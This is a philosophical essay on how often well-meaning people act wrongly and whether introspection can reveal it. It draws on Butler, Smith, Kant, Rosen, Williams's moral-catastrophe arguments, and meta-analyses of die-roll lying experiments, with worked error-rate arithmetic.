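# How often well-intentioned agents act wrongly, and whether introspection can estimate it

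## What it means to ask how often well-meaning agents do wrong

People who mean to act rightly still do wrong, sometimes because they lack a fact or a skill, and sometimes because they have a stake in the outcome and talk themselves into the answer that suits them. Moral philosophers have written about this for centuries, mostly to warn readers against the self-serving cases. More recently, psychologists have run experiments on how well people know their own motives, and statisticians have developed ways to estimate how many errors nobody noticed. This work bears on how often well-meaning people act wrongly and whether they can learn their own error rate through introspection.

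Suppose an official in a city housing office decides 1,000 applications for emergency accommodation a year. She reads the files, takes no bribes, and would be upset to learn that she had turned away a family with a right to a room. The rules settle some matters, such as the income limit, and leave others to her judgement, such as whether an applicant made reasonable efforts to stay with relatives. She likes to get home on Fridays, and a refusal takes one page to write up while an approval takes four. Few of the people she refuses appeal, and she seldom hears what became of the rest. In December she looks back, believes that nearly all her decisions were right, and wants to know how many were wrong.

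A *well-intentioned agent* sincerely aims to act rightly and believes, when acting, that the act is permissible. This definition is easy to meet. In *The Greatest Vice?*, LaFollette argues that most people who do wrong think their acts permissible at the time, including many who took part in atrocities. Pol Pot, under whose rule about a million Cambodians died, told an interviewer two decades later that his conscience was clear. LaFollette draws on history and offers no count, but a clear conscience is poor evidence of a low rate of wrongdoing.

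Her wrong decisions can come about in two ways. The first is *honest error*, a wrong act or false judgement caused by missing information, limited skill or chance, and not by her interest in the result. For example, she misreads a payslip, or a landlord's letter arrives a day late, and she refuses someone who qualified. The second is *motivated rationalisation* (rationalisation, for short), which is favouring a conclusion for a reason that does not bear on its truth, which then biases the search for justifications. For example, late on a Friday she leans towards refusing because it is quicker, and she goes through the file picking out every sign that the applicant could have slept at his sister's, though her wish to leave has no bearing on whether he could. *Ethics and Self-Deception*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, on which a desire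 can skew how a person gathers and reads evidence without any intention to deceive herself.

Some cases are hard to classify as one or the other. LaFollette tells of a friend who asked whether he would be at a professional meeting. He said he was too busy, without wondering why the friend had asked, and later learned that the friend was dying and had wanted to talk. LaFollette attributes this to inattention, since he would almost certainly have gone had he known. That makes it an error from missing information. But a busy person has some interest in not asking, and his own account, however sincere, is not quite enough to rule out that this played a part.

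### Counting the wrong decisions

Suppose a panel with unlimited time and all the facts reviewed the official's 1,000 decisions and found 60 wrong. Her *error rate*, the share of her acts that are wrong by a stated standard, is then 6%. The standard here is the office's rules as the panel reads them, and a different standard would give a different rate.

Suppose also that in December, before the panel sat, she had listed 12 decisions she now thought wrong. The panel agrees about 9 of them and finds that the other 3 were right. Her *detection rate*, the share of her wrong acts that she recognises as wrong, is 9 out of 60, or 15%. Her *false-alarm rate* for wrongness, the share of her right decisions that she judged wrong, is 3 out of 940, or about 0.3%. Most of the decisions she lists are wrong, but her total of 12 is only a fifth of the actual 60. In practice she has no panel, only her list,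 and estimating the number of unnoticed errors from the noticed ones is a statistical problem in its own right.

She could also start from the error rate of the whole office instead of her own list. If audits find that 8% of the office's decisions are wrong, that figure is the *base rate*, which is how common something is in a relevant group before one considers anything particular to the case. An outsider who knew only that she works there would guess that about 80 of her decisions were wrong. Her sense of having had a good year should change that guess only to the extent that officials who feel this way make fewer mistakes.

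None of this addresses how she reached her decisions. For that, we can imagine that the panel could also see which decisions she reached by rationalising, though no real panel could.

| | Reached honestly | Reached by rationalising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 890 | 50 | 940 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why the number of wrong acts and the share of honest mistakes among them need separate answers. Rationalising is bad for her accuracy: 29% of the decisions she reached that way are wrong, against about 4% of the rest. Yet two thirds of her errors are honest ones, simply because she decides honestly so much more often. If she could look into her mind and pick out all 70 rationalised decisions, she would have missed 40 of her 60 errors, and 50 of the decisions she picked out would be right. (An applicant she wanted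 to refuse may really have had somewhere to go.)

What counts as a false alarm also depends on what she is judging. If she grows anxious and decides that 30 of her 930 honestly reached decisions were rationalised, her false-alarm rate for rationalisation is about 3%, but that rate is no evidence about how well she spots wrong decisions.

### Introspection, self-observation and self-report

*Introspection* is learning about one's own motives and reasoning by attending to them from the inside. Schwitzgebel's encyclopedia entry *Introspection* (2024) limits it to current or very recent mental states. While the official writes a refusal, she can notice that she is tired, unsure, or hoping the file will turn out to be thin, but she cannot learn by introspection whether the sister has a spare bed. Introspection therefore gives her direct evidence of how she decided, but it is evidence of whether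 she decided wrongly only if the two are linked, for instance if she errs more often when she feels unsure. If she is asked in December why she refused a man in March, she has to remember or reconstruct her reasons. An introspective estimate for a whole year would therefore require notes that she made at the time.

*Self-observation* is learning about oneself from one's own behaviour and its record, as an outsider could. She can count how many of her refusals the appeal board overturned, or compare the share of applicants she refuses late on Fridays with the share on Tuesday mornings. If the files come to her in no particular order and the Friday share is much higher, something besides the merits is affecting her decisions, though she cannot tell from the comparison alone whether she is too harsh on Fridays or too soft on Tuesdays.

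LaFollette thinks people rely far too much on introspection when they could observe their own behaviour. Someone who has pleasant thoughts about helping others, but whom everyone else finds stingy, is not generous. This seems right about traits, which consist largely in how a person regularly behaves. It is less decisive about single acts, because rationalising on one occasion is not a pattern of behaviour. LaFollette admits that, despite knowing all this, he still often trusts his introspection over his behaviour.

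A *self-report* is what a person tells others about their own conduct or motives, whatever it is based on. If the official tells an auditor that she got about ten decisions wrong, she may be relying on introspection, her appeal figures, memory or a guess. The number may be low because she missed errors or because she chose not to report some, and the auditor cannot tell which from the number alone. An *informant report* is a description of a person's conduct or character by someone who knows them, and it has different gaps. The colleague at the next desk can see what the official does on Fridays but not what she was hoping to achieve.

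### Butler and Smith on self-deceit

Almost exactly the same question as the official's appears in the Psalms: "Who can tell how oft he offendeth". Joseph Butler quotes the verse in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), in a sermon on King David, who had slept with another man's wife and then arranged the man's death. When the prophet Nathan told him of a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb, David condemned the rich man to death and did not see the likeness to his own conduct. Butler estimated that David had by then gone nearly a year without showing remorse.

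Butler attributes such blindness to how people direct their attention. People cannot know what they do not attend to, and someone with a stake in the matter attends to one side. Such a person may deliberate at length, but more thought does little good because they are looking for reasons to justify the act, mostly to themselves, rather than trying to see whether it is right.

He expects this mainly in duties without fixed limits, which he calls "the very province of self-deceit". Oppression and lack of charity, for example, don't have the definite boundaries that murder and theft do. On his account, the official is far more prone to it when applying the reasonable-efforts test than when applying the income limit. He adds that a person can be partial about one passion or pursuit and judge fairly about everything else. If he is right, checking a hundred of her income calculations would reveal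 little about her Friday refusals.

Butler thinks people should assume a great deal of self-deceit in their own case until the strictest observation gives them particular reason to think otherwise. He argues that we all discount one party's account of a quarrel, even when we are sure the teller is not lying, because we suppose that he has misled himself. If nearly everyone is like this, it is odd for each person to claim to be the exception. This is sound reasoning from a base rate. Butler goes further, though, and holds that people who have never caught themselves in self-deceit may almost take it for granted that it has misled them badly. This step is more questionable, because it treats both catching oneself and never catching oneself as evidence of the fault. The argument survives because he allows that a strict enough search could clear a person.

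Butler proposes searching by asking what an enemy who knew you thoroughly would accuse you of. The official could probably answer at once. Butler thinks this works because self-deceivers keep an "implicit suspicion" of where the trouble lies, like spendthrifts who never open their accounts because they know in a general way that the accounts are bad. If so, introspection could at least direct her to the right files. But he gives no way to check that the suspicion is always there, and it would not help with honest errors, since nobody has a motive to look away from a payslip they misread.

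Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), says that we examine our conduct when we are about to act and again afterwards. Beforehand, passion makes us give our own side too much weight. Afterwards we are calmer and could judge as a stranger would, but the judgement often comes too late to be of use, and we so dislike thinking ill of ourselves that we avoid whatever would make us do so. Some people even revive old resentments so that their past injustice still seems fair to them.

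Smith uses self-deceit as evidence against philosophers who held that we perceive right and wrong by a special inner sense. Such a sense would be closer to our own passions than to other people's, so we should judge ourselves more accurately than we judge others. He thinks we plainly judge ourselves less accurately. His argument also counts against anyone who assumes that people must judge their own motives accurately because they are close to them. He calls self-deceit the source of "half the disorders of human life", but "half" is a figure of speech.

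His remedy is to judge by general rules, which people form by watching what others do and how everyone reacts to it. A furious man might think his enemy's death a fair return for a slight, but he has seen how such revenge looks when others take it and has resolved never to take it himself. The official could adopt a rule in the same way, after watching a colleague rush through his Friday files. The difficulty, which Butler had already raised, is that perhaps most of people's dealings with one another cannot be reduced to fixed rules.

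### Kant's doubt, and a reply

Immanuel Kant's claim in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) sounds like the most sweeping of the three. He argues that even when we examine ourselves as strictly as we can and find no motive except duty, some covert impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, and "we can never fully get behind the covert incentives". He adds that anyone who looks closely keeps finding the "dear self".

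This is a claim about motives and does not imply that people often act wrongly. In the same passage Kant concedes that most of our actions conform to duty. In the official's case, he would doubt whether she made her 940 right decisions because they were right. His test is also stricter than the one for rationalisation. If she weighs a file fairly and approves it partly because she enjoys being thanked, she has not rationalised, but for Kant the act still lacks moral worth.

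Twelve years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant made "know yourself" the first command of all duties to oneself, by which he meant knowing whether one's motives are pure. He accepted that a person can have a duty only to do what is possible, so if we have a duty to know our motives, it must be possible to know them. But the same principle implies that if we cannot know our motives, we have no such duty. Pablo Hubacher Haerle recognizes this in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* and does not rest his case on the duty. He argues that doubters rely on a "myth of the one true motive". Actions usually have several causes, and a person who correctly identifies one of them, other than by luck, knows a motive even if she misses others. On this view, knowing one's motives is hard but possible, and talking to friends or keeping a diary makes it easier.

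That may not be enough for the official. She can know that the applicant's thin file was one of her reasons for refusing him, but she needs to know whether she would have refused him on a Tuesday. Hubacher Haerle considers a stricter condition, which requires the motive to be a relevant cause and not merely some cause, and grants that scepticism looks more plausible under it.

Ware (2009), in *The Duty of Self-Knowledge*, looks for something that Kant's view allows us to know about ourselves. Kant suggested inferring one's character by observing one's conduct over time, but Ware replies that the same interested person still has to judge that conduct. He settles on conscience. I can be wrong about what my duty was, but on Kant's view I cannot be wrong about whether I examined the matter before acting. The official can therefore know that she stopped and asked herself whether the refusal was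 right. This is not very reassuring if Butler is right, because his self-deceivers also examine the matter, and would truthfully say so, but they do it with the wrong aim.

Other readers interpret the duty as easier to meet. MacKenzie (2025) takes it to include knowing that one is, like human beings in general, both flawed and of moral worth, and finds value in self-scrutiny even when it turns up nothing definite. Like a base rate, this general knowledge gives the official grounds to expect that some of her thousand decisions are self-serving, but it doesn't help her identify which ones. *Kant on Moral Self-Opacity* (2020) denies that Kant has to be read as a sceptic, since hidden motives can be widespread without being unknowable.

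Kant says it is impossible to settle "with complete certainty" that even one act came from duty alone, but estimating a rate does not require certainty about any single act. The official may never be able to say what decided a particular Friday refusal, but she can still learn from a year of comparable files that something about Fridays decided some of them. It is harder to tell from the figures whether that was tiredness, which would make those errors honest, or the wish to be home.

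## How the answer changes with the standard of wrongness

The panel that found 60 wrong decisions among the official's 1,000 files for the year applied her office's rules. A second panel might judge each decision by how it turned out and count 110 wrong ones. For example, it would find that some people she refused in line with the rules slept outside anyway, because the sister with the spare bed threw them out within a week. A third panel might ask only whether she believed in each decision when she signed it, and count none. Each panel would be counting correctly from the same files, so her error rate is 6%, 11% or zero depending on what "wrong" means. The rate also depends on what counts as one act.

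### Results, evidence and belief

Zimmerman, in *Living with Uncertainty*, sets out three views of what a person ought to do. On the Objective View, she ought to do whatever is in fact her best option; on the Prospective View, what is best in light of the evidence; and on the Subjective View, what she believes is best. He imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs. One is in fact best for the patient, the doctor believes another is best, and the third is best in light of the available evidence. Whichever drug she gives, she acts wrongly on two of the three views.

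The belief standard is not much use for estimating how often well-intentioned agents do wrong, because their error rate is about zero by definition: they believe, when acting, that what they do is permissible. The standard also has ugly consequences if the agent's own values count. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, gives the example of Achilles, who might have thought martial glory the highest good. On such a view, he could have been morally required to drag Hector's body around the walls of Troy.

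Choosing whether to judge by results or by evidence is harder. If we judge by evidence, some of the official's 40 honest errors no longer count as errors. When the landlord's letter arrived a day late, her refusal fitted all the evidence she had. Misreading the payslip is still an error, because the correct figure was on the page.

The best-known example in favor of judging an act by the agent's evidence comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, and Mason (2013) quotes it in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Jackson thinks it is obvious that she should prescribe drug A. But if results decide what is right, prescribing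 drug A is wrong, because one of the other two would have cured him completely, and Jill knows this when she prescribes it.

Judging by evidence gives the answer Jackson wants, provided that "best" does not mean "most likely to turn out best", since drug A has no chance of turning out best. Zimmerman first worded the Prospective View roughly, as "probably the best option", but his considered view is that people should choose their best bet. This is usually the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, partial relief 8 and death −1,000. If drug A is certain to bring partial relief, its expected value is 8. A guess between B and C has an expected value of half of 10 plus half of −1,000, or −495.

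Now suppose that Jill sees 1,000 such patients.

| What Jill does | Wrong by results | Wrong by evidence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives drug A every time | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses between B and C every time | about 500 | 1,000 | about 500 |

If the doctor is careful, her error rate is 100% judged by results and zero judged by the evidence she had. She could halve her error rate by results, but doing so would kill about 500 people. Counting errors by results treats an imperfect skin treatment and a death as one error each, so a decent doctor would not aim for a low count.

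Some philosophers accept the odd verdict. Mason reports that Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insists that the right act is the one that would in fact be best. The review of Zimmerman's book suggests a possible defense. Conscientious people normally avoid acts they know to be wrong because they can usually find one that isn't. Jill can't identify such an act, so she commits a small wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. This defense is coherent, but it implies that a good person may knowingly act wrongly very often.

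Mason points out that people use "right" in all these senses for different purposes. When Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, it is natural for her to say that B would have been the right choice, because she wants to do better next time. Her patient can still say that she did the right thing. Zimmerman objects that a doctor who asks what she ought to do needs one answer, not three. That seems correct for someone who has to act, but someone counting errors afterwards can report both figures if they are labelled. The gap between them measures how much harm came from missing information rather than poor judgement.

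Standards of wrongness can also differ in which evidence they count. Suppose an official never reads page seven of a file, which contains a letter saying that the applicant's sister has been evicted. In his later book, Zimmerman counts only the justified beliefs that the agent has actually formed. This excludes any belief the official holds without good reason, and also what she would have learned by reading on. The reviewer objects that, on this view, prisoners would have a right not to be tortured by a Nazi doctor only if the doctor appreciated that their suffering mattered. Another problem is that people rationalise partly by not looking at the evidence, and this standard could clear them of wrongdoing when they do. Mason's version avoids this because it uses the beliefs a reasonable agent would have in the circumstances about the facts, the probabilities and what matters. It would count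 the letter, since a reasonable official would have read page seven.

### Demanding standards, omissions and units

On the Objective View as Zimmerman states it, an act is wrong whenever the agent had a better option. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives a similar standard statement of objective consequentialism, on which a right action is one that has the best consequences. Taken literally, this makes nearly every act wrong, because almost anyone could be doing something better at almost any moment. The official may approve an application correctly, but she could also have telephoned the family that evening so that they slept better. The error rate would therefore be close to 100% for good and bad people alike. If morality required only that people respect one another's rights, many of their options could be equally good, and the error rate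 for the same conduct would be far lower.

Omissions raise the rate too, and they are hard to count. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that over a billion people are desperately poor or horribly oppressed, and that rich societies could give them much more aid than they do. If it is wrong to give nothing, and the official gives nothing all year, she might have done one wrong, or twelve (one for each payday), or one for every time she bought something she didn't need. There is also no obvious total to divide by, since the number of things she did not do is unlimited. The only remedy is to choose the occasions in advance. For example, we can work out on what share of paydays she gave as much as she should have, given a view about how much that is.

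The answer depends just as much on whether we count acts or people. Suppose 100 officials each decide 1,000 applications, and 6,000 of the decisions are wrong, a rate of 6% per act. If every official made 60 of the errors, then 100% of them acted wrongly at some point, but if ten officials made 600 each, only 10% did. Over a long enough period, the share of people who have ever acted wrongly is of very little use, because it can be close to 100% even when nearly all acts are right. For example, an official with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each decision has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 decisions.

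### Wrong acts and blameworthy acts

A high rate of wrong acts need not mean a high rate of blameworthy ones. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes Ed, who strays onto private land while walking through the woods. Ed acts wrongly because he has no right to be there. He is to blame if he ignored clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and missed them. Failing to look up the property lines at the municipal office doesn't make him blameworthy, because ordinary prudence doesn't require walkers to do that.

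Rosen argues that ignorance of moral principles excuses people in the same way. He imagines a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves at a time when everyone agrees that it is terrible to be a slave, but nobody objects to slavery. The lord may be as reflective and concerned to do right as anyone could reasonably expect. It would have taken a moral genius to see that the practice was wrong, so Rosen concludes that the lord acts wrongly but is not culpable. He says much the same of an American father in 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he takes seriously thinks as he does.

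Rosen later developed this into a general argument, which FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs in ten steps. In a shorter form it runs:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if she neglected some duty to inform herself, such as asking questions or stopping to think, and is to blame for that neglect.
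3. She either neglected the duty knowingly or did so out of further ignorance, and in the second case we have to go back to step 1.
4. So every blameworthy wrong is, or results from, an act that the person knew at the time she had most reason not to do.

Rosen adds that we can never be confident that anyone has acted in this clear-eyed way, so we should suspend judgement about blame. FitzPatrick thinks this is the weakest part of the argument. He says he knew perfectly well that he shouldn't be eating his third helping of ice cream that week, and he notes that people often feel guilty even as they act. The earlier steps are more troubling here. Since well-intentioned agents don't think they are acting wrongly at the time, step 4 implies that they are to blame only for wrongs they can trace to an earlier occasion when they knowingly failed to do what they should. Even if they often act wrongly,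 only a tiny share of their acts might be blameworthy.

FitzPatrick replies that people can be to blame for ignorance they never knowingly brought about. He describes a businessman who closes a firm, eliminating many jobs, and has persuaded himself that this is merely aggressive when it is ruthless. FitzPatrick considers him culpable if he reached that view through arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity, and if we could reasonably have expected better of him. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, thinks Rosen would answer that an arrogant man believes other views aren't worth his time, so his neglect of them also comes from ignorance. She considers the dispute a standoff.

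Harman's view is stricter than FitzPatrick's. She thinks many people reason carefully about ethics, listen to critics and still reach terrible conclusions, so blaming only the careless would excuse too many people. She proposes that people have a duty to believe the moral truths that bear on their actions, and that those who fail to do so are often to blame because they care too little about what matters. Her view fits how most of us feel about a sincere mafioso who kills a shopkeeper out of loyalty to his family. It is less convincing for the Sumerian lord, and Harman accepts that people like him were unlucky in the circumstances that made them bad in some respects.

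In the official's case, these views disagree most about the 20 wrong decisions that she reached by rationalising. FitzPatrick would probably blame her for most of them, and for any of the 40 honest errors that she made through laziness. That would put her rate of blameworthy decisions at 2% or a little more. For Rosen, the number of blameworthy decisions depends on whether she ever noticed that she was rationalising and let it go on, and it might be three or none. Her rate of wrong decisions is 6% on either view. An agent can also deserve blame for an act that is right by results, as Jill does if she guesses between drugs B and C and happens to pick the cure.

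### Wrongs that a whole society fails to recognise

So far the panel has taken the office's rules as given. Suppose one rule bars anyone who moved to the city within the past two years, and the official correctly refused 200 people under it. Suppose also that the rule is a grave injustice which nobody in her country has noticed. Her wrong decisions then rise from 60 to 260, and her error rate from 6% to 26%.

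Williams thinks some injustice of this general kind is likely, and on a far larger scale. By *moral catastrophe* he means serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility. He gives two arguments that present-day Western societies are committing one without knowing it.

The *inductive argument* starts from history. Nearly every other society has practised oppressive discrimination, fought needless wars or routinely tortured people. Many of those responsible, such as crusaders and inquisitors, seem to have believed sincerely in what they did, though Williams says he is no historian and this is largely his impression. Hundreds of generations have thought they had the right values. We are in much the same position, so we are probably wrong about something serious too.

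An obvious objection is that societies have learned from these mistakes. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) says that the argument's more vulnerable premise is that the present resembles the past, but calls it the height of arrogance to think that we have reached a final understanding of morality. This answers only an extreme form of the objection, because someone can believe that many moral errors remain and still think that abolishing slavery removed one of the largest.

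Williams's better reply is that the Romans, who congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, were right that this was progress but could not see how much further there was to go. He adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. This is a persuasive argument that some serious errors remain, but it doesn't establish whether they are as numerous or as bad as earlier ones. Progress can also reverse. Linch (2019) added a comment to *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* two years later, saying that societies may also do horrifying new things in the name of good.

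It is harder to say by whose standard past societies were wrong. We judge them by our own values, and they would look bad to us even if values had drifted without getting better or worse. We therefore can't infer progress from the historical record alone. But this doesn't help anyone who wants to argue against Williams, because if there are moral truths and our values have only drifted, we have even less reason to think that ours are correct.

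The way to escape Williams's conclusion is to deny that there are moral truths of the kind he assumes, and he says he is writing for readers who accept them. An essay in The Philosopher criticises a dogmatic form of belief in moral truths and describes the tempting alternative, which is to treat any tribe's moral beliefs, including our own, as merely data about that tribe. On that view, the slaveholders broke our code but not their own, and the induction supports only the prediction that our descendants will condemn us. Some past errors, however, were factual. Williams mentions antisemites who believed that all Jews belonged to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation, and that belief was false whatever one thinks about ethics.

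### Fifteen small chances

Williams's *disjunctive argument* rests on the number of issues on which a society could be badly wrong, not on history. These include abortion, prisons, foreign wars, farm animals, world poverty and duties to future generations. Suppose there are 15 such issues, and we are 95% confident on each that current practice is not catastrophic. If the issues are independent, the chance that none of these practices is catastrophic is 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is.

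Linch notes that this assumes independence, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In every row of the table below, each of the 15 possible catastrophes has a 5% chance.

| How the chances are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All 15 are real or none is | 5% |
| They share one possible cause | 10% |
| They are independent | 54% |
| No two can both be real | 75% |

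The second row shows a hypothetical case with a 10% chance that our whole way of thinking about morality is badly wrong. If it is, each practice has a 50% chance of being catastrophic, and if it isn't, none of them is. Each practice still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 10%.

Williams thinks that 54% is too low, partly because many of the possible catastrophes exclude each other. For example, we may punish criminals far too harshly or far too leniently, but not both. He is right that such pairs push the figure up. But other errors tend to occur together, which pushes it down. If we are wrong to give less weight to people who are distant from us, we may be wrong about both foreign aid and future generations. I see no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so the true figure could be on either side of 54%.

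The 5% is also a guess, and people are not good at telling a 5% chance from a 1% chance. At 1% each, 15 independent issues give a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. Someone who is confident that the overall chance is no more than 20% can also reason backwards and conclude that the average chance per issue is at most about 1.5%. Williams could fairly answer that 15 issues is a short list and that it leaves out errors nobody has thought of yet. His argument shows that confidence about each practice separately doesn't justify the same confidence about all of them together, but we shouldn't put much trust in the 54% itself.

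### Why looking inward and asking around both fail

If the Sumerian lord had examined his motives, he might have correctly found a sincere concern for honour and fairness. But he was wrong about slavery, and a false moral conviction can feel as certain as a true one. The remedies Butler and Smith proposed would not have helped him either. An enemy who knew him thoroughly would have accused him of cheating his business partners, not of owning slaves, since the enemy probably owned slaves too. If he had formed general rules by watching how everyone reacted to others' conduct, he would have learned that slavery was acceptable.

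Agreement among peers is good evidence that they are right only to the extent that their errors have separate causes. If ten officials each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the chance that all ten misjudge it is one in ten billion. But if all ten learned the same unjust rule in training, they will agree and all be wrong, and asking a hundred more with the same training would add nothing. Methods that estimate error rates from how often judges disagree have trouble with shared errors because these produce no disagreement.

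Peers may also share a motive for overlooking a wrong. Harman draws on Michelle Moody-Adams, who points out that practices like slavery greatly benefited the people who thought them permissible, and that a whole privileged group can avoid seeing a wrong because none of its members wants to see it. Introspection might be able to detect that motive, but nobody in the group would give the others a reason to look for it. The people harmed by a practice are better placed to object to it, though their objections may never reach those who benefit.

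Sometimes no single person has enough information to recognise a wrong. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that it is wrong to harm conscious beings, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who knows how to make nets that spare them. The dolphins will keep dying unless these three talk to each other and someone then persuades the fishermen. He therefore wants societies to treat progress in ethics and science as urgent. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that if people are systematically biased towards certain moral errors, a freer exchange of moral ideas could make things worse. The objection is weaker against the scientific part of the proposal, because researchers can test whether a net kills dolphins without first agreeing whether that matters.

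## How often people lie and cheat when it can be counted

No one can count the wrongs a whole society overlooks. Lying for money is easier to study, because nearly everyone agrees it is wrong and liars know they are doing it. Liars seldom admit it, but researchers can measure how much a group lies without finding out who lied. Researchers have also handed in thousands of lost wallets to see what happened to them, and asked people to keep diaries of their lies.

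### The arithmetic of a private die roll

Suppose 1,000 housing officials each roll a die in private. Anyone who reports a four gets $10, and everyone else gets nothing. A fair die comes up four one time in six, so about 167 officials should report a four, but 350 do.

If nobody who rolled a four denied it, then about 183 officials lied. Only the 833 who rolled some other number had a reason to lie, so the share of tempted officials who lied is 183 out of 833, or 22%. In general, if a share *r* of the group reports the winning result and chance alone would give *p*, the estimate is

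(*r* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

which here is (0.35 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.22.

The percentage of liars depends on which group is counted. The same 183 liars are 18% of all the officials and 52% of those who collected the $10. The estimate is also rough when the group is small. If only 100 officials took part and 35 reported a four, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 33%.

One roll per official is not enough to tell whether 22% of the officials would lie about every losing roll or every official would lie about 22% of losing rolls. Ten rolls each would distinguish the two, because more than a fifth of the officials would claim ten fours in a row in the first case, but only about one in 36,000 would in the second.

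### What the experiments found

Most die-roll experiments pay more for higher numbers, which makes liars harder to count, because someone who reports a five may have rolled any number. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, therefore measured how much money people gained by lying. Their 2019 revision combines 90 studies with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. The average score was 0.234, on a scale where a group scores 0 if it earns what honest people would earn on average and 1 if everyone claims the largest prize. If each pip paid $1, honest people would average $3.50, and a group with this score about $4.09.

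So people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, though nobody could have caught them. This share barely changed with the size of the prize, though the most people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. People who reported many times did not claim more over time. Some people lied without claiming the maximum, because reports of the second-highest prize on a six-sided die were more common than chance allows.

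Abeler and his co-authors then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the chance of winning rose from 10% to 60%, the share who lied went up by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to people wanting both to be honest and to look honest, since a false claim is less suspicious when more people can truthfully make the same one. In another experiment, a computer recorded the draws, and people exaggerated less. Nobody reported a worse result than the true one, which supports the assumption that winners don't deny winning.

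If that explanation is right, the rate of lying depends heavily on how easily a lie can pass for an honest answer. A housing official who wanted to refuse an applicant dishonestly would run far less risk of being caught by using the reasonable-efforts test, where honest refusals are common and hard to check, than by misstating the applicant's income.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) analysed 558 experiments with about 44,000 participants. They included more kinds of experiment and tried to estimate the share of people who lied. The last column of the table uses a scale like Abeler's, on which 0% means people reported what honest people would, and 100% means everyone told the largest possible lie.

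| Task | How people could cheat | Share who lied | Size of the group's lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Tell another player that the worse option is better for them | 51% | 51% |
| Die roll | Report a better roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | Claim to have solved more number puzzles | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | Report the winning side | 30% | 31% |

Abeler's team concluded that people lie surprisingly little, while Gerlach's team found that in three of the four tasks, about half of people lie. These findings are compatible because many people lied by less than they could have. In the matrix task, nearly half the participants claimed to have solved more puzzles than they had, but participants overall claimed only 17% of the puzzles they had failed to solve.

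The matrix task is also the only one of the four in which honest error is a serious possibility. Participants are unlikely to misread a die, for example, but Gerlach and colleagues note that in the matrix task they may miscount their answers or wrongly believe they have found a solution.

The 52% for die rolls is an upper bound. It is estimated from how many people reported the lowest-paying roll, assuming that nobody lies to get the least money. If 17% should report that roll and only 8% do, about 53% of those who rolled it must have lied. But they had the most to gain from lying, so people with better rolls probably lied less.

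The share of people who lied also varied by setting, from 49% in laboratories to 41% online or by telephone and 26% in field experiments. Part of this gap arose because researchers used different tasks in different settings, but after adjusting for that and other differences, the field rate was still 15 percentage points below the laboratory rate. Students made up 63% of the observations. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish striking results.

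### How far to trust the averages

In *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn examined some of the experiments in which Gerlach's team had estimated that 100% of participants lied. In one, students could roll a die in front of the experimenter for a chance at €2 or in private for a chance at €1. Choosing the private roll makes sense only for someone who plans to cheat, and the 100% estimate covered only the 47% of students who chose it.

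In another experiment, 60 students flipped a coin four times and were paid €1 for each tails they reported. About four of them should have got no tails at all, but nobody reported this, so the estimate was that everyone lied. This is weak evidence, because even if only half of the students were willing to lie, there would be about a 15% chance that nobody reported zero tails.

Another study accounts for 48 of the 163 coin-flip results because it had three conditions in each of 16 countries. The prize was a Lindt chocolate, and only 18% of people lied to get one. Counting this study once would raise the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%. In their reply, Gerlach's team acknowledged some errors and reported corrected rates of 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips.

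The corrections therefore changed little, but the bloggers' broader objection still holds, because the average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. In one experiment, 12 Franciscan nuns rolled dice and apparently told no selfish lies, and more studies of such nuns would lower the average. A more exact estimate would mostly reflect the choice of experiments, but it seems reasonable to conclude that between a quarter and a half of people will tell a small anonymous lie for money when an experiment invites them to.

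Some research on dishonesty has also relied on fabricated data. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a well-known 2012 paper which claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom. Data Colada had published strong evidence that someone made up the mileage figures in its field experiment with car-insurance customers. *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers in the same area in 2023. Neither of the meta-analyses was among the retracted papers, but any faults in the studies they combine also affect their results.

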